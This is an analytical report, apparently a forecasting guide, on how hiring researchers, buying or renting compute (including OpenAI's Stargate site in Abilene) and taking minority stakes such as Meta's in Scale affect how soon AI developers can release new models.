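Newcomers also take up other people's time. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The people who know the project have to stop and train the recruits, managers have to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

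Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It fits best where the work is tightly connected and the deadline is near, as in the last weeks before a final training run. Small experiments are easier to divide among researchers, because one group can test data mixes while another tests model designs, and the two groups need to coordinate only occasionally.

The more people search the same territory, the more often they find the same things. Economists represent this with an exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of algorithmic improvement depends on research labour L raised to a power λ:

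rate of improvement ∝ L^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvements if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. Duplicated work pushes λ below 1. The formula holds everything else fixed, including how much has already been discovered, and it treats all researchers as equal.

### Whether a few people matter most

Companies that pay tens of millions of dollars for one person clearly believe that some researchers contribute much more than others, and they have a reasonable case. An improvement in training efficiency applies to all the compute that a company uses for training. An idea that cut the cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 by 5 per cent would have saved about $25 million, on Denain and Wu's estimate, and the same idea is worth more each year as budgets grow. Scientific output is also very unequal. Azoulay and colleagues cite older research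 showing that only a tiny minority of scientists advance their field through published work, and in their own data co-authors' output fell more when the star who died had been more heavily cited. Their 112 stars came from roughly the top 5 per cent of the profession, so the average loss may understate what the very best contribute.

One argument that star hires add less is that outsiders credit the best-known researcher for results that usually come from a team with good tools and a great deal of compute. Nolan notes that the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had 29 named authors. Groysberg and colleagues cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30 per cent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 per cent to the institution. Investors seem to have shared the doubt, since a bank's share price fell by an average of 0.74 per cent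 when it announced that it had hired a star.

Stars may also hold other people back. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) summarises a later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, which looked at whole fields after a star's death. The star's collaborators published much less in the field, but the number of papers by everyone else rose by 8 per cent on average, and the extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many came from newcomers to the field. Inside companies, stars may take money and attention from their colleagues. Research on financial analysts by Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato, described by IESE Business School, suggests that lower-status colleagues lose resources when a star arrives. At an AI developer the scarce resource would be chips, and a new hire who has negotiated a large allocation leaves fewer for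 other people's experiments.

Some researchers probably contribute as much as many average ones, but fame and pay are poor guides to who they are, and their value depends on what the company hiring them lacks. A company where nobody has run training at the largest scale may save months by hiring a few people who have, while a company that already has fifty such people gains much less from one more. A forecast should therefore allow a small chance of a very large effect, but shouldn't apply a large multiplier to every well-known researcher.

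### From a list of hires to weeks saved

A forecaster can combine all this in six steps:

1. Count the hires who will work on research for the next model, and subtract those the company would have made anyway.
2. Give unusually strong researchers a higher weight, reduced for the tools and teammates they leave behind.
3. Multiply by the share of the period in which the hires will be productive, allowing for settling in and departures.
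4. Subtract the time that existing staff spend on training them.
5. Divide by the existing research staff, and apply the exponent λ for duplicated work.
6. Convert the extra output into time, and add the time saved by knowledge the hires bring with them.

Suppose a company has twelve months of research left before it fixes the recipe for its next model. It announces 60 hires, who all start at once. Without them, it would have averaged 400 researchers over those twelve months. The numbers in this example are invented, though the departure rates roughly follow the figures for real developers.

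Of the 60 hires, 15 will work on products or policy, and the company would have hired another 15 of them anyway. That leaves 30 additional researchers. Five are senior people who each did the work of three average researchers at their old employer. If their output falls by 20 per cent after the move, as in the study of analysts, each will do the work of 2.4 average researchers. The group therefore adds the equivalent of 25 + 5 × 2.4 = 37 average researchers.

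If each person's output rises steadily from nothing to its full level over six months, the group delivers 75 per cent of a full year's work. If 15 per cent of them also leave, spread evenly over the year, the share falls to 68 per cent, or 25.2 researcher-years. Each of the 30 newcomers takes up a tenth of a colleague's time in training over the first six months. That uses 1.5 researcher-years and leaves 23.7. Research labour therefore rises by 23.7/400, or 5.9 per cent. With λ at 0.7, research output rises by 4.1 per cent, and the company finishes twelve months' worth of research about two weeks early.

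New hires also bring knowledge. Suppose they know results that the existing team would have needed ten weeks to find. If half of these results apply to the company's own models, and two-fifths of those would have reached the company anyway through papers or other recruits, the hires' knowledge saves 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or three weeks. Together with the earlier saving, this brings the model forward by about five weeks.

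The table sets this middle case between a pessimistic and an optimistic one, with the same 30 additional researchers in each.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each of the five senior hires | 1 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Time to reach full output | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Share who leave within the year | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Colleague's time per hire while settling in | 20% | 10% | 10% |
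| Extra researcher-years | 11.2 | 23.7 | 63.0 |
| Exponent λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Increase in research output | 1.4% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Time saved by extra work | 5 days | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Time saved by knowledge | none | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Total | under a week | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |

Changing one number at a time in the middle case shows which inputs are most worth researching. Halving the settling-in time saves only three more days. Raising the departure rate to the 34 per cent that Kim found among acquired workers reduces the saving by about two days, since most leavers have already done some work before they go. Departures delay the model after next more, because the company has paid for the training and lost the person. By contrast, weighting each senior hire at 10 rather than 2.4 saves another two weeks, and the estimate for carried knowledge makes up more than half of the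 total. It is therefore worth finding out what the senior hires worked on, how recently, and whether the company already had people who could do the same.

All three cases assume that the new hires have a full year of research ahead of them, because people who arrive just before the final training run contribute mainly what they already know. The cases also assume that the company has enough chips to test the new hires' ideas.

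## Turning invested money into usable compute

Only a small part of the compute spending that companies announce becomes chips that researchers can use within the year. In November 2026, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). At its third-quarter spending rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take more than 20 years to spend that amount.

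A commitment is a promise to pay over the life of a contract, so its start date is more useful to a forecaster than its total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) breaks down the lower total in the October version of Anthropic's filing. Contracts worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to 20 years. Another $125 billion to $150 billion pays for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, too late for a model due in 2027.

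Capital expenditure figures also include spending that doesn't immediately add compute. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2026, but some of that pays for future leases and power contracts or for maintaining existing systems.

### From commitment to running chips

A developer can build with borrowed money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged within a few months of the announcement. A company set up to finance the chips borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt. Lenders release the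 chip loan in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and should have paid out around $24 billion, or 70 per cent of it, by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

Construction takes longer. The best-documented large project is Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. OpenAI announced it in January 2025. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the builder Crusoe put up eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs them for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Crusoe had started work in mid-2024. The first building took 16 months, but a forecaster who counted from the announcement would conclude that it took eight.

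TechRepublic's *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas* gives the original schedule, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the actual dates from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. The table lists capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the maximum rate at which one Nvidia H100 chip can perform 8-bit operations.

| Buildings | Announced for | Working by | Delay | Site total, H100-equivalents |
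|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first half of 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 3 months | 127,000 |
| 2 | first half of 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 6 months | 255,000 |
| 3 and 4 | mid-2026 | 23 May 2026 | none | 509,000 |
| 5 and 6 | mid-2026 | 10 September 2026 | over 2 months | 764,000 |
| 7 and 8 | mid-2026 | 1 November 2026 | 4 months | 1,019,000 |

The whole Stargate site in Abilene took 29 months to build, counting from land clearing. It ran a few months late but holds far more chips than early reports suggested. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*, citing Bloomberg, gave a target of 64,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by the end of 2026. Crusoe's figure of 50,000 chips per building implies about 400,000 across the site.

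Estimates of Abilene's cost also differ. Epoch AI puts it at $31.2 billion. TechSpot's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia chips* reports $40 billion for chips and another $15 billion raised for the buildings. Depending on the estimate, a billion dollars buys about 18,000 to 33,000 H100-equivalents, including the buildings. On the lower cost estimate, the site is about 6 per cent of Stargate's $500 billion.

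The other six American Stargate sites are further behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that construction there began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and projects that five will be complete in late 2028. The sixth, in Ohio, has no projected date. Plans can change after work begins. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

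A finished building may still have to wait for power. Abilene had a head start because a 200-megawatt substation had been there since 2022, and after an expansion in 2024 it could supply the first two buildings. The larger substation for the rest of the site was still unfinished in January 2026. Other sites can face a long wait to join the grid, so at least three of the seven Stargate sites will generate their own power from natural gas, which is faster but costs more. How long a site has had a power connection is therefore a useful clue to how soon it will open.

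Announced power figures are also hard to compare, because some companies count only the power for computing equipment while others include cooling and lighting. Abilene has 824 megawatts by the narrower count and 1.2 gigawatts by the wider one, so mistaking the wider figure for the narrower one would overstate the power for its computing equipment by nearly half.

Even specialists can misjudge how much of a site is running. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts because four buildings looked complete from above. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle then implied that only about half of that was operating. Epoch AI halved its estimate within a week and moved the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November.

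Chips take from a few weeks to six months to go from sale to use. Some wait in storage or in transit, and engineers must then install, connect and test them. In 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. A new generation of chips can take longer, and in early 2025 overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks to the first building in June 2025, and the building was fully working about three months later. For another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI allows six months between a building's completion and full operation.

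When a company is buying chips quickly, even a short delay between buying them and running them means that many are not yet working. If the number of chips a company owns triples every year, that number grows by a factor of 3^(1/4), or 1.32, each quarter. With a delay of one quarter, 1/1.32, or 76 per cent, of the chips are working. Epoch AI estimates that 69 per cent of Google's AI chips and 74 per cent of Meta's were working at the end of 2025.

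A working chip also delivers much less than its rated capacity. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of the theoretical maximum, and that reinforcement learning usually achieves less than 20 per cent. Better software can therefore give a company as much extra compute as a large purchase of chips, and sooner.

Developers can skip most of these stages by renting a cluster that is already running. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI equates to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Google's price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on long contracts at the end of 2025. Even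 after allowing for a rise of about 30 per cent in rental prices in early 2026, Google agreed to pay more than twice the long-contract rate, presumably to have the chips sooner.

Anthropic also paid more to get compute sooner. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute bill, and told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity on multi-year terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, largely for this reason. For a model due within a year, a short-term rental is better evidence of extra compute than a much larger deal for an unbuilt data centre.

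### What is left for experiments

Once a cluster works, the developer has to divide its computing time between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Epoch AI breaks down total spending at three companies, in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
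| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | included in "other" | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | 2,900 (30%) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the documents the companies published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from reports in The Information, based partly on the company's own "optimistic" projections near the end of the year.

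Press figures for Anthropic's spending seem accurate to within about 10 per cent, judging by the company's own filing. The press reported planned compute spending of around $6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and the filed figure was $5.6 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, compared with a reported $3 billion. The filing doesn't show whether the reported split for 2025 is right.

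R&D compute spending includes the final training run, which accounted for about 10 per cent of the total at OpenAI, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Only the R&D totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the chips' likely efficiency and rental prices. They matched each period's spending to models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for compute months before a release.

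The MiniMax share depends heavily on the Hailuo family of video models. Excluding Hailuo lowers the share to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 24. Denain and Wu had expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do, because followers can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

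Research compute is what remains of a compute budget after serving customers and running final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and customers. If final runs took a tenth of R&D spending, as they did in 2024, about 45 cents of each dollar spent on compute went to research compute. The same calculation gives about 61 cents for MiniMax and 84 cents for Z.ai, which had few customers to serve.

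These are averages, and new spending may be split differently. A developer that is turning customers away will probably use new chips to serve them first, while one with few users can give nearly all its new chips to researchers. Companies rarely announce the split, but a forecaster can look for signs of a shortage, such as usage limits, delayed launches or expensive short-term rentals.

### How much compute the largest developers have

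Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers had in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The table also includes growth since December 2024, calculated from the median estimates for both dates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Growth in 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
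| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× | chip purchases and a guess at its share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× | a rival's memo and press reports |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× | chip purchases and a guess at its share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× | company filings and satellite images |

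The estimate of OpenAI's compute is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that power using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the power-based estimate.

The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, but the gap in cloud spending was even wider. According to press reports, Anthropic spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

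A parent company's capital expenditure is poor evidence of how much compute its AI laboratory can use. Google and Meta, the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many out. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business. Epoch AI combined this figure with its own guesses about DeepMind's share of each half. Its estimate of Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's compute, about half, relied partly on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI describes it as "vibe-sy".

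SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX's filings and public statements give chip counts for its data centres. SpaceXAI's compute has since changed a great deal, as SpaceX has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic while expanding Colossus 2.

### How many months a purchase is worth

Because developers' compute grows so fast, a large purchase may bring a company only to where it would soon have been anyway. Suppose its capacity grows by a factor g each year, and a purchase multiplies today's capacity by m. Without the purchase, the company would have reached the same capacity after t years, where g^t = m, so:

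t = ln m / ln g

If capacity already grows fourfold a year, a purchase that doubles it brings capacity forward by half a year (ln 2 / ln 4). At threefold growth, the gain is 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The table also gives the gain in months for smaller purchases.

| Purchase as a share of current capacity | 2.5× yearly growth | 3× growth | 4× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
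| 25% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Fourfold growth in computing capacity is a reasonable baseline for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which implies roughly another fourfold rise once newer chips are counted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

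The leaders can't grow that fast for long, because the world's supply is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the leaders' growth slows to that rate, the same doubling will equal nine months of growth instead of six.

The formula applies only to capacity that the company would not otherwise have had. The trend of fourfold growth a year already includes large purchases. To quadruple its capacity in 2026, OpenAI had to add about 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Abilene, one of the largest AI data centres in the world, added 764,000 that year, or about 15 per cent of the increase. Forecasting an earlier release for OpenAI's next model because of Abilene would have counted that growth twice.

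Delivery times reduce the gain further. Suppose a company orders extra capacity equal to everything it has today, and the chips start work 16 months later, as at Abilene's first building. If its other purchases continue at the fourfold rate, it will already have 6.3 times today's capacity when the chips start, so the order will add only 16 per cent. The gain falls from six months to about five and a half weeks. If the company instead rents the same amount from a cluster that is already running, it keeps nearly the full six months.

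The six-month gain also applies only to compute. Over six ordinary months, a company doubles its compute, improves its training methods and hires more people. The purchase doesn't speed up the last two, so if nothing else changes, a given level of capability arrives less than six months early. How much less depends on how well extra chips can substitute for researchers.

In practice, a purchase often changes how the company divides its compute, among other things. Suppose a developer uses half its capacity for customers and half for R&D, then doubles the total and gives all the new chips to researchers. R&D compute triples, reaching that level ln 3 / ln 4 years, or 9.5 months, sooner. If all the new chips go to customers, R&D gains nothing directly.

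Effects can also build up over time. Extra experiments may lead to more efficient methods, which make every later chip more useful. Serving more customers brings in revenue for the next purchase, and researchers may join a company because it has more chips. Any of these could push the total gain beyond the limit. But a company that spends next year's budget early may buy less when that year comes, leaving it with the capacity it would have had anyway.

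### Whether more compute goes with better models

If compute largely determined capability, the developers with the most chips would have the best models. The table compares developers' compute capacity in December 2025 with their ECI scores in August 2026, which leaves eight months for the chips to contribute to a release. It omits Meta because Meta's near-frontier model came out in October, after the August scores.

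| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Best ECI score, August 2026 | Growth in compute, 2025 | ECI gain, August 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 161.7 | 4.5× | 11.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 157.1 | 3.8× | 11.3 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 162.5 | 5.7× | 18.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 156.2 | 3.0× | 9.2 |

Compute capacity is only weakly related to the scores. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity but a slightly higher score, and Google DeepMind had more than two and a half times SpaceXAI's capacity but scored less than a point higher. The rank correlation is 0.4, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. With four companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high more than a third of the time. If we instead compare compute in December 2024 with scores in August 2025, we can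 include Meta, and the correlation across the five developers is only 0.1.

Growth in compute matches the gains in score much better. The four developers rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is the best of three comparisons on the same few companies. The compute estimates are also uncertain enough that the true order could be different. Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2024, for example, could have been from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. Better models may also lead to more compute, since they bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew roughly fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and in May the company agreed to rent Colossus 1.

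Total capacity is also a crude measure of what goes into a model. It includes the chips that serve OpenAI's roughly one billion users, and it doesn't account for how well each company trains its models. Moonshot is not among the five developers in Epoch AI's capacity estimates, yet its best score rose by 16.8 points over the same year, more than OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's or SpaceXAI's.

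## What a minority stake in a data or infrastructure firm buys

Any staff, data or chips that come with a minority stake depend on agreements the companies sign alongside the share purchase. To judge the stake, a forecaster needs to know what those agreements provide that an ordinary contract would not.

| What the buyer may get | Could it bring a model forward? | Would an ordinary contract do the same? |
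|---|---|---|
| Staff | Yes, if they do or lead research | Often, through job offers, but a founder may be hard to hire without paying the other owners |
| Priority in supply | Yes, if the model is waiting for the supplier | Usually, if the buyer pays extra or reserves capacity |
| Custom work | Yes, mainly in post-training | Usually, since data firms already tailor their work |
| Information about rivals | Possibly, if it reveals which methods work | No, and a stake doesn't cancel the supplier's duty of confidence to other customers |
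| Denial of the supplier to rivals | No, but it may slow rivals while they find a replacement | Yes, if the contract is exclusive |
| Financial return | Only later, if the profits pay for research | No |

Priority delivery is easy to overvalue, because it saves time only if the developer would otherwise have to wait for the data. Suppose a developer needs a set of expert-written problems for post-training, and a stake in the supplier cuts the delivery time from eight weeks to five. If the model will be ready for post-training in six weeks, the developer saves two weeks. It saves no time if pretraining will take another ten weeks, since the problems would arrive before then even without the stake.

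### Meta's stake in Scale

When Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that Meta's shares carry no votes and that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to move. Meta still has a senior executive on Scale's board, because Wang kept a seat, and Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) describes him as its chairman.

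SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly forming superintelligence lab amid Llama 4 Behemoth delays* (2025) reports that Scale had a network of more than 100,000 data workers. They included historians and scientists who wrote and graded examples for post-training, at up to $100 per annotation, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

Meta had been a Scale customer since 2019 and didn't need a stake to buy this work. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to spend about $200 million there in 2025. Meta's $14.3 billion investment would have covered about 71 years of spending at that rate.

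Meta said the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models", and Scale said the agreement would substantially expand their commercial relationship. But Jason Droege, who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, said of Meta in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), "There's no preferential access that they have to anything." If he is right, the shares gave Meta no priority over other customers.

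Many observers concluded that Meta was paying for Wang. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* calls the deal the most expensive "acquihire" ever, meaning a purchase made to get a company's staff. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how Meta's new AI lab grew out of a phone call between Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Dennis Cinelli, Scale's finance chief at the time, rejected the "acquihire" label in a CNBC interview that Newsio (2025) republished. He pointed out that Scale was still signing large deals and that most of its employees had stayed. These points are a good answer to the claim that Meta had left Scale without staff or business, but they don't explain what Meta was paying for.

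The price is ambiguous too. Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, which would make 49 per cent worth about $6.8 billion. Meta paid $7.5 billion more than that, which could be the price of hiring Wang. However, Scale reportedly expected sales to grow from $870 million in 2024 to more than $2 billion in 2025. If its value had grown at the same rate, the whole company would have been worth about $32 billion, slightly more than the deal implied. Meta may have believed it was getting a chief AI officer as well as a fairly priced investment.

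### What happened to Scale's customers

Companies that compete with Meta worried that Scale's work for them would reveal their research plans to Meta. Reuters reported that customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products. Its sources said that Google planned to move all its key contracts elsewhere, that Microsoft was backing away, and that xAI wanted to leave. None of the three companies commented. Scale said its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customer data.

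Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported that OpenAI's finance chief said the relationship would continue. Three days later, Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, quoted a spokesperson confirming that OpenAI was ending it. The spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide, and that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's needs. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, OpenAI denied that it was leaving because it feared Meta would see its trade secrets.

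Customers had other reasons to leave besides the stake. Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. TechRepublic reports that Scale had also left confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in unsecured Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit.

Cinelli said in late 2025 that Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", but wouldn't name them. At the time, Scale's website listed Meta as a customer, but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

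Even if Meta hoped to deprive its rivals of data, other companies were ready to supply it. Handshake, which recruits academic experts, told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight. Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both companies had something to sell, but Google's plan to switch suppliers quickly, which its contracts allowed, supports their claims. Five months later, Google DeepMind released its record-setting Gemini 3 Pro. The switch may have delayed Google by a few weeks, but it clearly didn't keep the company from the frontier.

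### Whether Meta relied on Scale afterwards

Meta kept using Scale's competitors. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's new lab considered Scale's data poor and preferred Surge and Mercor. Meta disputed that Scale's work had quality problems. Mercor was running a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 data labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which cites Business Insider. Mercor abruptly closed the project that November, but it and Meta were still working together the following spring. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the work only after hackers breached Mercor.

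The Mercor breach also shows how much a data supplier can know about its customers, since it may have exposed training methods as well as personal data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as Mercor's customers. Competing developers routinely trust the same supplier with sensitive material, so Scale's customers had good reason to care who owned the company. No report shows that Meta obtained their secrets through its stake in Scale.

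Meta also gave data work to its own employees. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the Applied AI unit, which Zuckerberg created in March 2026, drew in engineers to help collect data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 6,500 people and describes the anger of engineers drafted to label data. This doesn't prove that Scale had failed, because some of the work may have needed Meta's own programmers. But Meta would have had less reason to use them if it had been guaranteed all the good data it needed.

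### Scale after the deal

A month after Meta's investment, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14 per cent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. According to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*, Droege told employees that the data-labelling business had hired too many people too quickly. He didn't blame the loss of customers, although the timing suggests it contributed.

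Scale survived by selling more to governments and large businesses. In Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege describes a Defense Department agreement worth up to $100 million, which followed a $99 million deal with the US Army. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that Scale had its highest revenue ever in 2025 and reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Sales had recovered since the summer, but were only about half of what Scale had reportedly expected before the Meta deal.

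Frontier developers became less important to Scale's plans. In August 2026 Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became its chief executive. Scale's applications business, which builds AI systems for organisations, was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies data to AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that Scale had about 1,300 full-time staff by mid-2026 and quotes the company as saying that it was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to serve customers better.

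It's unclear whether the lost customers came back. Faisal mentions OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves, but this may describe its past work. The customers Sina Finance lists are Meta, the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Defense Department. Sina Finance still gives Scale's latest confirmed valuation as $29 billion, the figure from Meta's purchase, so no later investor has set a new one.

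The stake itself probably did very little to speed up Meta's model development. Any large gain would have come from Wang and the colleagues who moved with him, and forecasters should estimate it as they would for other senior hires.

At the cost of the Stargate site in Abilene, the $14.3 billion Meta invested would buy about 260,000 to 470,000 H100-equivalents, including buildings. That is 26 to 47 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute at the end of 2025. With capacity growing fourfold a year, it equals two to three months of growth, not counting any construction delay. This comparison slightly understates the deal's value, because Meta still owns shares that it may be able to sell, while chips lose value quickly.

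### Chip makers' stakes in their customers

Suppliers often invest in infrastructure firms. In 2023, Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. In January 2026, it bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares, and the companies said the money would help CoreWeave secure land and power more quickly. At Abilene's cost, $2 billion pays for only 36,000 to 66,000 H100-equivalents, but CoreWeave can build more if the investment helps it borrow.

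An ordinary contract between the investor and the firm may matter as much as the shares. In September 2025, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia committed to buying any capacity CoreWeave had left unsold, until April 2032. Lenders care whether a data centre will have customers, so such a guarantee should make loans easier to get.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shows that the final sum can be far smaller than the one announced. In September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter wasn't a binding contract, and Nvidia warned investors that November that a final agreement might never follow. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. A forecaster who had counted on $100 billion of chips in September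 would have overstated Nvidia's contribution more than threefold.

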